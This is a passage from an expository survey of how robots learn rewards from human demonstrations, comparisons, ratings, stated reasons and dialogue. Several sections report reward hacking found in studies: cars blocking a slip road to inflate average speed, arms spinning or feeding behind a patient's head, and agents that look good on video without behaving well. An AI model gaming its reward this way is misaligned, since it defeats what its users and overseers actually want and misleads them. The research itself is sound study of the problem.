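Here φ₁ is the total of the first feature along the trajectory, w₁ is its weight, and β₁ is the attention the user paid to it. If the user doesn't care about the laptop, its w is 0. If they care but weren't paying attention to it, its β is 0. The product is 0 in both cases, so the demonstrations look the same, and the robot has to ask the user which is true.

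It decides what to ask about as follows:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to the apple.
2. The system measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that the user controlled carefully should vary little.
3. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to the feature, because a spread that is large for tilt may be normal for distance.
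4. It considers every possible set of underspecified features, which for four features makes 16 sets, and picks the most probable.
5. It names those features to the user, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.
6. It learns from all the demonstrations together. The new ones count mainly as evidence about the named features, and the old ones as evidence about the rest.

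In simulation, this recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and after the robot named the underspecified feature. The researchers chose that feature in advance, so the study tested the robot's explanation but not its ability to detect the feature.

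The differences in the learned reward were small. On a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test trajectories, the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories rose by 0.021 after the explanation. It fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot. The gain depended on the last step of the method, a special weighting of the features. When the researchers gave all features equal weight in the explained demonstrations, the reward fell by 0.017, much as in the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant.

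The explanation did affect what people paid attention to. Participants who received it overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, while those who had watched the robot often misidentified the problem. After the explanation, participants also controlled the other features less carefully, which is a risk if the system treats those demonstrations as evidence about every feature. The explanation did not significantly reduce their workload. Five participants preferred it, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. One who liked watching said it was easier to make a small change to a path they could see.

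### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Naming the feature still leaves the user to demonstrate the thing they found hard to demonstrate. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the study that simulates the coffee-carrying arm, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with preference queries. They use the same diagnosis to set the robot's starting beliefs, which they call an *informed prior*:

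| Feature | What the demonstrations showed | Starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | The user controlled it well | Keep the estimate from the demonstrations |
| Distance to the person | The user neglected it | Start with no opinion |
| Distance to the apple | It has no bearing on the task | Close to zero |

The robot then chooses questions by information gain. Since it is now mostly uncertain about how much the person matters, it picks pairs of trajectories that differ in how close they come to the person. Without this correction, it would start from whatever the careless demonstrations suggested, perhaps that the person doesn't matter, and would use its first questions to undo that.

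Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior in simulation on the coffee task and a second task, in which an arm carries a utensil past a stove and a person. The informed prior did 13.0% better on average than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

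The robot can also tell the user what to look at, with a sentence such as "Please focus on these features when comparing the two trajectories." It then assumes that the answer depends only on those features. In simulation this helped at first, but when only one feature was underspecified, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The method requires the squares of the feature weights to add up to at most 1. If answers about the person push the weight on the person up to 0.9, the weight on the laptop can't exceed 0.44, even though the user never said that the laptop matters less and never had to balance the one feature they were asked about against the others.

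In a study, twelve people answered questions under every combination of with or without the informed prior and with or without the explanation. Each of the four conditions had two tasks of ten questions. The informed prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when the other was present. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, and they reduced the reported workload. However, participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, a difficulty that also appeared in the simulation.

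These results show that targeted questions help people teach a reward, but the participants were teaching a reward that the researchers had set. The researchers told them the four objectives, showed them three good trajectories, and measured success against that reward. They also told the system which feature was underspecified. At home, the robot could ask about the wrong feature, and its user might not yet know how much that feature matters to them.

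### Total reward or regret?

The Bradley-Terry formula needs a number for each clip, and researchers disagree about which number best explains people's choices. The usual candidate is the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret instead, which compares the clip with the best behaviour available. In a world without chance events,

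regret = best possible total from the start of the clip − (reward in the clip + best possible total from its end).

Suppose that the arm is five steps from the coaster and loses 1 point per step. The best possible total from there is −5. One clip shows two steps towards the coaster and another shows two steps away:

| Clip | Partial return | Best total from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the coaster | −2 | −3 | 0 |
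| Two steps away from it | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The formula predicts that the user will pick each clip half the time if it uses partial returns, but will pick the first clip 98% of the time if it uses regret. Most people would surely pick the first. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit and the other shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return.

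They collected people's comparisons of behaviour in a grid world and found that regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. Policies trained on rewards learned with the regret model also tended to match the true objective better. This fits the behaviour of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who tended to favour clips of a racing game that showed any progress towards passing another car.

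If people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by partial return, it will misinterpret their choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake, in which the system learns how good each action is compared with the best one and treats the result as reward. For the two clips above, the system needs rewards that produce a gap of 4 points over two steps. It could assign 0 to each step towards the coaster and −2 to each step away, or it could assign 2 and 0. Under the second reward, an arm could earn unlimited points by rocking back and forth, as it could with praise. Clips of equal length can't distinguish these rewards, because adding the same amount to every step leaves the gap unchanged. Knox and colleagues prove that the partial return model can fail to identify the right reward when trajectories may differ in length,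 while the regret model, given unlimited comparisons, always leads to the same best policies as the true reward.

The regret model also has a weakness with non-experts, because it assumes that they can recognise good moves. A novice may mark the arm down for swinging away from the coaster, not knowing that it has to turn its elbow before it can reach the spot. The two models also treat luck differently. If someone wins the lottery, judging by the outcome favours buying the ticket, while judging by regret usually doesn't. The models give the same answer if chance plays no part and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. For short household tasks, showing the whole task could therefore avoid much of the difference. But longer clips take longer to watch, and Christiano and colleagues found that the system learned less from them per second of video.

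### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Instead of fitting the model to people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to answer as a chosen model assumes. "RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They wanted to change how participants turned a reward into a choice, without changing the reward itself. They tried three ways of doing so:

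| Change | Result | Could a real system use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret beside it | Answers closely followed the chosen model | No, because calculating these numbers requires the true reward |
| Train people to judge by one of the models | Answers closely followed the chosen model, but in a new task people no longer followed one of the models | Yes, but it may be tiring |
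| Reword the question | Answers moved towards the chosen model, though significantly only for some models and settings | Yes, at almost no cost |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that applying the training to a new task may have been too exhausting. This would be a serious drawback for a household robot, whose user would have to apply the training to every new chore. Rewording the question is more realistic. "Which clip shows better decisions?" points users towards regret, and "Which clip has the better result so far?" points them towards partial return. These wordings are only examples, and a designer would have to test whether users understand them as intended.

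People may also change their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. Such answers may be a better guide to the user's values, but they no longer predict what the user would choose for themselves.

### Repairing a written reward

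Learning a whole reward from comparisons wastes whatever the user or a language model has already managed to write down. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to it:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

The method trains a policy on the current reward, then collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or an imitation of a few human examples. It uses the comparisons to update its correction to the written reward, then repeats the process. This focuses the comparisons on reward hacking, because the trained policy exploits errors in the written reward.

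In the coffee arm example, the written reward counts only steps. The trained arm takes the short route past the person, which scores 4 points more than the reference policy's detour, but the user prefers the detour. Either subtracting 6 points from the short route or adding 6 to the detour would make the formula predict this choice with 88% probability. The method favours subtracting because rewards that cause reward hacking usually score some bad behaviour too highly, and because a bonus for the detour would also reward anything clumsy that the reference policy did along the way.

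The loss has three parts that produce this behaviour. The first is the usual penalty for failing to predict the user's choices. The second keeps the correction small on both trajectories if the written reward already ranked them correctly. If the written reward ranked them wrongly, the third keeps the correction small on the trajectory the user preferred. The last two parts weaken over time, in case the written reward was too low rather than too high.

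Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small gardening game. In the traffic task, the written reward was based on average speed, and the trained cars learned to block the slip road so that nobody could merge in front of them. Policies trained on the repaired rewards matched or outperformed those from every alternative, including learning from comparisons alone, and usually needed fewer comparisons. The method matched or beat the alternatives even with a random reference policy.

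The researchers simulated all the answers to these questions from the true reward, because hiring experts for so many comparisons would have cost too much. A person would also struggle to compare some of them, since a trajectory in the insulin task runs for 5,760 steps. The approach looks more practical for a ten-second coffee trip, where a language model could write the first reward and the user could compare the arm's new route with its old one.

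### Rating one trip at a time

A comparison can't show that both trajectories were bad. It also carries at most one bit of information and requires the user to watch two trajectories. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, ask the user to rate each trajectory in a category such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their method, R4, takes one trajectory from each category, ranks them by the total reward its reward model predicts, and compares these ranks with the user's ratings.

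Suppose the user rates three coffee trips as neutral (1), good (2) and bad (0), while the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference:

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this number. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they don't show which small adjustments would reduce it. R4 therefore uses smoothed ranks, which change gradually as the predicted totals change.

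R4 uses only the order of the categories. It doesn't require a point value for "good" or assume that all good trips are equally good. This may explain why ratings can work despite Christiano and colleagues' finding that people give consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores. Users' standards can still drift, as they did in the live ratings that Ji and Chen re-examined. R4 can add a category when better behaviour appears, or merge the lower ones once the agent's behaviour no longer falls into them.

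Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate recorded movements of one or both of two simulated robots, giving 100 ratings per robot. Participants chose how many rating categories to use, which ranged from four to 12, and some categories contained only one movement. Agents trained with R4 still learned faster and performed better than agents trained on the same ratings with an older method. The participants rated their workload at about 2 out of 7.

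Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with three preference-learning methods using only simulated answers, with no comparisons from people. R4 learned significantly faster than every other method in three of six tasks and reached higher final performance in four, even though each comparison showed the simulated user twice as many trajectories as a rating did. Simulated answers are common in this field. They cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms on people other than themselves.

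### When to ask for each

| Guidance | Most useful when | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The user can do the task, and the robot doesn't yet know which behaviour to consider | A feature the user cares about varies widely from one demonstration to the next |
| Comparisons | The user can judge the task but not perform it, or has to weigh one feature against another | The user reverses their answers to similar questions, or often can't decide |
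| Ratings | It matters whether behaviour is acceptable at all | Nearly every trip gets the same rating |
| Comparisons that repair a written reward | The written reward works except in a few situations | The agent keeps finding new ways to earn the written reward |

Demonstrations and comparisons work well together when the demonstrations come first. A few demonstrations show roughly how to carry the cup, and comparisons can then determine how much extra time a wider path around the person is worth. Across Merker and colleagues' two studies, participants also reported far less physical demand when answering comparison questions than when guiding the arm by hand. Overall workload did not differ significantly, so choosing between trips may take about as much thought as demonstrating one.

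The comparisons are best shown in simulation, because some of the most useful ones involve behaviour that would be dangerous on a real robot. If the user sees only safe trips, the robot may never learn how strongly they object to unsafe ones. The video also has to show what the user needs to judge the behaviour, or the agent can learn to look good on video without behaving well.

None of these methods records the user's reasons, although asking for a reason might settle an ambiguity faster than another comparison.

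## Learning the reasons behind a judgement

A reward model trained on a user's choices without the reasons behind them can learn the wrong reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every question shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the user always prefers the large box. A reward model can predict all of these answers from colour alone. If the arm later encounters a large blue box and a small red one, it may pick up the small one.

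Suppose that a box's reward is one weight for being large plus another for being red. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these predictions:

| Weight on "large" | Weight on "red" | P(large red box over small blue box) | P(large blue box over small red box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

All three sets of weights fit the user's answers equally well, just as two cup-carrying policies fitted every lesson with the laptop on the left. *Causal confusion* means learning to reward something that accompanied the preferred behaviour in the examples, such as the colour red, rather than the behaviour itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) links it to goal misgeneralisation and cites a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin,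 even though the reward was correct throughout training. A user's reason can correct a reward model, but an agent trained on the corrected reward could still learn the wrong goal.

### Accurate predictions, failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three tasks where a simulated arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. They generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known true reward. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

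| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the reward was at fault, not the policy training. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the examples, and the arm learned to fold up and spin. In the feeding task, nearly all the examples approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low *signed* distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, so a spoon behind the patient's head rates better on this measure than one at the mouth.

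The predictions were accurate because the test comparisons showed the same kinds of behaviour as the training comparisons. Reinforcement learning then drove the policy towards behaviour that neither set contained. So a user can't take high accuracy as evidence that the agent has learned their reasons.

Random errors in the answers and missing information each made the policies worse while accuracy stayed high. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

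Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features matter. Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved performance on the reaching task but not on the feeding task, where the model had misused a relevant feature. A user who said "what matters is how far the spoon is from the mouth" would have named the right feature without ruling out the signed distance.

### Splitting the reward along the reason

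Hwang and colleagues add a *rationale* to the comparison, which is the user's stated reason for a judgement, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, works as follows:

1. A language model converts the rationale and a short description of the task into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The language model itself doesn't change during training.
2. A neural network converts each trajectory into a list of the same length. Training changes only this network.
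3. The reward is the dot product of the trajectory's embedding and the task's, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.
4. The method splits the trajectory's embedding into a part that points along the rationale and a part at right angles to it.
5. Training adjusts the network until the part along the rationale explains the user's choice.

If φ is the trajectory's embedding and ψ the rationale's, the split is

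part along the rationale = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

part at right angles = φ − part along the rationale.

For example, a trajectory might have the embedding (3, 4), a rationale (1, 0) and the task direction (0.6, 0.8). Real embeddings have many more dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The part of the trajectory embedding along the rationale is (3, 0), which contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the reward. The part at right angles to the rationale is (0, 4), which contributes 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so the total reward is 5.

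Suppose the user preferred this trajectory to another with the embedding (3, 1), whose reward parts are 1.8 and 0.8. The totals are 5 and 2.6, so the ordinary formula already predicts the user's choice with 92% probability, which leaves little to correct. But the two trajectories don't differ along the rationale. ReCouPLe applies the formula only to the reward parts along the rationale, gets 50%, and keeps adjusting the network until the larger cube scores higher because it is larger.

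Another term in the loss discourages other explanations of the choice. The strict version, ReCouPLe-EC, penalises the squared difference between the parts of the two rewards at right angles to the rationale, here (3.2 − 0.8)² = 5.76. The looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, lets these parts differ but trains the difference along the rationale to be larger than the difference between them. A final term limits the rationale's share of the reward, which is 36% for the first trajectory, so the reward can still include things the user didn't mention.

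### Swapped colours and a new task

In the first experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. After training on 1,000 comparisons per task, the researchers swapped the colours. The second experiment used 2,000 comparisons for each of three tasks (pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall) and then tested the reward model on lifting the puck with no wall in the way. The table shows how often each model ranked a pair of trajectories correctly in these tests, with the cube models trained on one or two tasks:

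| Method | Picking up a cube, colours swapped | Placing a cube, colours swapped | New puck task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% | – |
| Comparisons only, several tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% | 54.7% |
| Rationale as an extra training signal, without the split | 62.0% | 80.0% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 82.0% | 94.0% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 63.3% | 80.7% | 62.7% |

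The strict version did best in these tests, but not on every task. When the models trained on all four cube tasks, it scored 86.0% on pulling, compared with 91.3% for the method that uses the rationale without the split. It still ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly in the new puck task.

Colour misled the models more when their input was camera images. A model trained only on comparisons for picking up cubes got 16.7% right after the swap, far below chance, so it had mostly learned colour. With all four tasks, the model trained on comparisons alone got 53.3% right, while ReCouPLe-EC got 96.0%.

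Reasons also reduced the number of comparisons needed. On picking up cubes, ReCouPLe-EC ranked 73.3% of pairs correctly after 200 comparisons per task, while learning from comparisons alone reached 69.3% after 2,000. When a quarter of the comparisons came with a rationale, ReCouPLe-EC still ranked 78.3% correctly, which matters for a user who won't explain every answer.

Most of the improvement came from ruling out other explanations. Removing the term that does this lowered average accuracy on the two cube tasks from 87.2% to 72.6%.

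A script generated every rationale. For the cubes, the rationale always gave the true reason, in one fixed wording or, in a further test, in 16 paraphrases. For the pucks, the script named a component of the true reward, and was more likely to name one that contributed more to the preference. If two components contributed 2 points and 1 point, it would name the first 73% of the time. The experiments therefore show what a reward model can gain from reasons that are mostly right. Hwang and colleagues list this reliance on dependable rationales as a limitation.

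### Picking a feature, or leaving a comment

Earlier methods collect reasons in more restricted forms. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a *feature query*, which asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. The system assumes that people tend to name the feature that made the biggest difference:

P(user names feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × difference in f between the two trajectories)

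Here β represents how reliably the user identifies the feature. The system treats both the choice and the named feature as evidence about the same weights, so neither alone determines them.

Ten students each trained two simulated cars to drive the way they wanted, one using 20 plain comparisons and the other using 20 comparisons with feature queries. When they compared the cars on ten new roads, they chose the one trained with feature queries 74% of the time. This is better evidence than most studies in this field provide, because the participants judged the cars by their own preferences rather than assigned ones. However, the sample was small, and everyone in it had at least a year's driving experience.

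In a pilot study, people's comparisons were also more consistent when paired with a feature query. The estimated β for the comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65, so for two trajectories one point apart, the chance of picking the better one rises from 83% to 99.6%. Thinking about the reason may have helped, but the system also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are easier to compare.

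*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what the user leaves out. If someone prefers a box because of its size, the method infers that colour didn't matter, swaps the colours of the two boxes, and adds the result to the training data with the same answer. This supplies the missing comparison, in which the large blue box beats the small red one. If there are four features and the user mentions one, a single answer yields seven extra comparisons, one for each way of swapping some or all of the other three. The method can also ask the user to compare features directly, for example which of two mushrooms has the better colour. In a user study about mushroom foraging, the richer questions didn't take significantly more effort to answer.

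Both methods need a list of features that the user can understand. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people write an optional comment instead, and have a language model match it to the list. In their example, a robot moves down a corridor among people. A user says that the preferred robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace". The language model turns this into two entries:

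| Feature | Did the robot do well? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to human | Yes | High |
| Speed | Yes | Low |

The system then finds the part of the trajectory where the robot was farthest from people and the part where it was slowest, and trains the reward model to score both parts higher. Users can also criticise the trajectory they preferred in a comment, which they can't do with a comparison alone. For example, a user might choose the second trajectory but add that the robot came unnecessarily close to a group of people. The system would then lower the reward for that part.

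The user in the corridor also mentioned the wall, but the wall isn't in the entries because the feature list contained only distance to the goal, distance to people and speed. Free text doesn't help when the system has no feature for what the user describes.

### Explaining a push

A physical correction is as ambiguous as a choice. Someone who pushes the coffee arm away from the laptop may also push it higher and closer to the person, and a system that learns from the push alone will change the weights of all three features. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the push with what the user says at that moment. A language model reads the words together with a description of the scene and the effect of the push. For each feature it estimates whether the user was talking about it, how its weight should change, and how clearly the words imply that change. The new weight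 is

new weight = old weight + a × (change in the feature caused by the push) + b × (change in the weight suggested by the words),

where a = σ² / (Λσ² + 1) and b = 1 / (Λσ² + 1). Λ is high for features the user wasn't talking about, which keeps their weights nearly fixed. σ² is high when the words are vague. With invented values for both, the formula gives:

| What the user says about the feature | Λ | σ² | a (push) | b (words) |
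|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something clear, such as "keep away from the laptop" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Something vague, such as "careful there" | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Nothing | 100 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The user's words largely determine the update if they are clear, but the push determines it if they are vague. A feature the user ignores hardly changes, even if the push affected it.

In simulation, with scripted sentences, a version that updated the weights from the words alone did about as well as the full method. In a user study, 15 non-experts used a steering wheel and their own words to teach a simulated car. Each taught it with corrections alone, with the language-only version and with the full method, on a different road each time. Here, though, the full method recovered the intended weights significantly more accurately than either alternative. Participants also preferred it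 overall and found it more understandable and collaborative than corrections alone, though not significantly easier to use.

The difference came from how participants spoke. They often used indirect phrases such as "move to the right lane", which named an action but not the reason for it, so the system relied more on their steering. One person told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the system avoided the wrong update that steering corrections alone would typically have produced. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", which the language model could correct because there was a cone on the road. Abi Nader and colleagues report the contradiction and the slip as single cases and did not measure how well the method handles such errors in general.

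The weakness of relying on words alone had not shown up when the sentences were scripted, so ReCouPLe's results, which also come from scripted rationales, may be better than they would be with people. Even the participants in the QuickLAP study had an easier task than a home user would, because the researchers showed them the behaviour they were supposed to teach.

### Editing what the robot attends to

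All of these corrections assume that the robot has the right features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses the user's words to change the list of features and then learns their weights from demonstrations. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can make three kinds of edit:

- It adds distance to the laptop if the robot has no such feature, and writes the code that measures it.
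- It generalises the feature from the laptop to all electronic devices, after inferring that the user wants to protect electronics.
- It masks features that now seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. In a separate test, twelve people, five of them new to robots, typed corrections for simulated robot arms over five rounds. They rated FLEX significantly higher than two other systems for understanding their intent, although the researchers had told them which preference to teach.

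The second edit involves the most guesswork. Most people who protect a laptop from coffee would protect a phone too, but one user may care only about the laptop because it belongs to their employer. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones, which a personal robot most needs to learn from its user. FLEX also doesn't infer weights from the user's words, so "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't change how much the distance counts.

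### Do people know their own reasons?

These methods work best if the reason a person gives for a choice is what led them to make it, and psychologists have long doubted whether it is. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps, and some cited details that only the rejected face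 had.

The stocking experiment suggests that if users answering preference queries tend to favour the clip on the right, they will probably explain their choice by something in the clip, such as smoothness. Showing the clips in random order prevents position from favouring one kind of behaviour, but it doesn't make the explanation true.

Stockings and strangers' faces are hard cases because the options were identical or the choice mattered little. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Someone who grabs a robot arm as it carries coffee over their keyboard almost certainly knows why. It is less clear that someone choosing between two safe trips knows whether they chose for speed or smoothness. People can also be wrong about what they want in general. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think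 they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but prefer a more defensive one.

### When the reason is wrong or incomplete

Incomplete reasons are probably more common than false ones, since people rarely list everything that mattered. The methods differ in how they treat the rest. These entries follow from the algorithms and not from experiments:

| Method | The user leaves out a real reason | The user gives a false reason |
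|---|---|---|
| ReCouPLe-EC | Training stops the omitted reason from explaining the choice | Training makes the false reason explain the choice |
| Feature queries | Comparisons can still reveal it | Later answers can outweigh it |
| Pragmatic feature preferences | The extra comparisons treat it as irrelevant | The extra comparisons repeat the mistake |
| PREDILECT | The comparison still counts, without a highlight | The reward changes for the wrong part of the trajectory |
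| QuickLAP | Its weight hardly changes, whatever the push did | Clear but false words outweigh the push |
| FLEX | The robot may lack the feature or mask it | The robot adds or generalises the wrong feature |

The method from Peng, Sun and colleagues can add a false comparison even when the user's reason is true. The coffee arm's user from the first section has penalties of 0.3 points per centimetre for the person and 0.1 for the laptop. One trip stays clear of both. Another, equally long, intrudes 20 centimetres on the person and 80 on the laptop, so it loses 6 and 8 points. The user prefers the first trip and says only that the second came too close to the person. The method then swaps the two trips' laptop distances and records that the user would still prefer the first. But the first trip now loses 8 points for the laptop and the second loses only 6 for the person, so the user would prefer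 the second.

ReCouPLe-EC has a similar weakness, because the term that ruled out colour as an explanation would also rule out the laptop. The looser version allows for unstated reasons, and Hwang and colleagues recommend it when many different reasons could explain the choices, but it gave much less protection against the colour swap. A method that relies more heavily on the stated reason is better at removing accidental explanations but also more likely to remove real ones.

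Wrong answers do less harm in feature queries. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, when users named features at random, the system learned about as well as it did from comparisons alone. Letting users answer "I don't know" improved the results further, so a system shouldn't require a reason when the user doesn't have one. But a real person's mistakes may not be random. Someone who always says "safety" because it sounds sensible, but chooses the faster trip, would push the weights in the same wrong direction every time.

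A system can check a user's stated reason by asking about a case where that reason and a rival one predict different choices. Suppose the user says they chose a box for its size, so the robot gives size a probability of 90% and colour 10%. It then shows them a large blue box and a small red one. Under the predictions in the first table, choosing the large box raises the probability of size to 99.8%, while choosing the small red one lowers it to 14%. If the user chose the small red box, the robot would have to ask about the conflict to find out whether they had been wrong about their reason or had only now discovered that they liked red.

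## Drawing out the user's values through conversation

A user who finds out while answering questions about boxes that they like red ones may have had no preference about colour beforehand. Psychologists use the term *preference construction* for forming a preference while answering a question rather than reporting one already held. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) build a system around this idea in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They credit the idea to Baruch Fischhoff, whose 1991 paper on eliciting values has the question "Is there anything in there?" in its title, and to a 2006 overview by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. On this view, people bring general values to an unfamiliar question but still have to work out what those values imply for it.

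### What counts as respectful?

Blair and colleagues had people judge whether a blue agent behaves respectfully in a simulated orchard. The orchard is a 6 × 6 grid divided into four plots, each owned by a different agent. The blue agent earns reward for picking apples but not for picking up garbage. Of the three grey agents, one moves around and two stay still.

Most people value respect, but few have considered what it requires in an orchard like this one. Suppose a user labels ten trajectories. At first they call the agent disrespectful whenever it enters somebody else's plot. In the seventh trajectory, the agent enters a neighbour's plot only to clear garbage, and the user approves. From then on, they object only if it takes apples. A reward model trained on all ten labels has to either treat some of them as mistakes or learn a compromise between the rule the user gave up and the one that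 replaced it.

This is a change in the criterion itself, unlike the drifting standards in live ratings. More labels don't help much until the user has settled on a criterion, so it makes sense to help them do that first. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which people reported their preferences more accurately after reflecting on them.

### Are preferences good stand-ins for values?

Most methods for learning a reward skip this step and treat the user's choices as what the agent should satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the "preferentist" approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Under this approach, an agent with one user is aligned if it acts to satisfy that user's preferences as far as possible. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the approach: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means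 maximising preference satisfaction, and that training on preference data is a sound way to make AI safe.

The first assumption matters most for a personal robot. A preference ranks options, and the same ranking can come from different values. One user prefers the detour around the laptop because they look after their belongings, another because their employer owns the laptop and would be angry if it were damaged. If the employer gives the laptop away, the second user may stop caring about it, but the robot could not predict this from their earlier choices. A preference can also conflict with the user's own values. Someone who values patience may still prefer the fast trip past a guest when they are late, and regret it afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that supporters of the approach already acknowledge some difficulties, including anti-social preferences, changing preferences, and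 inferring preferences from behaviour. They argue that dealing with these properly means no longer treating preferences as basic.

There is still a good case for using the user's choices. A choice between two trips is concrete, takes seconds, and gives a testable prediction, whereas "I value respect" rules out almost nothing until somebody applies it to a case. Choices also reveal trade-offs that people struggle to put into words. And if the agent stops deferring to the user's preferences, something else has to decide what the user's values require, and that could mean overruling the user in their own home.

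These arguments support using preferences as evidence of values, which is a weaker claim than the preferentist one. An agent that treats a choice as evidence can ask why the user made it, and can give it less weight if the user later explains that they were in a hurry. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the agent should do when a choice and a stated value conflict. A conversation can at least reveal such a conflict.

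### The dialogue step by step

Blair and colleagues call their system Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. The user types in a value, such as respect, and the dialogue then goes through these steps:

1. **Varied examples.** The system sorts a large pool of trajectories into groups of similar behaviour and picks the most typical one from each group.
2. **The user's critique.** The user watches these trajectories and explains in one to three sentences whether the agent acts respectfully in each.
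3. **A guess at the criteria.** A language model reads the explanations alongside text versions of the trajectories, and states which features the user seems to be judging by.
4. **Alternatives.** The language model also suggests features the user hasn't mentioned.
5. **Reflection.** The user replies to the guess and the suggestions. If their definition has changed, they can go back and explain the first examples again.
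6. **Uncertain cases.** The system finds the trajectory it is least sure how to judge, asks the user about it, and repeats this until its uncertainty is low everywhere in a second pool.

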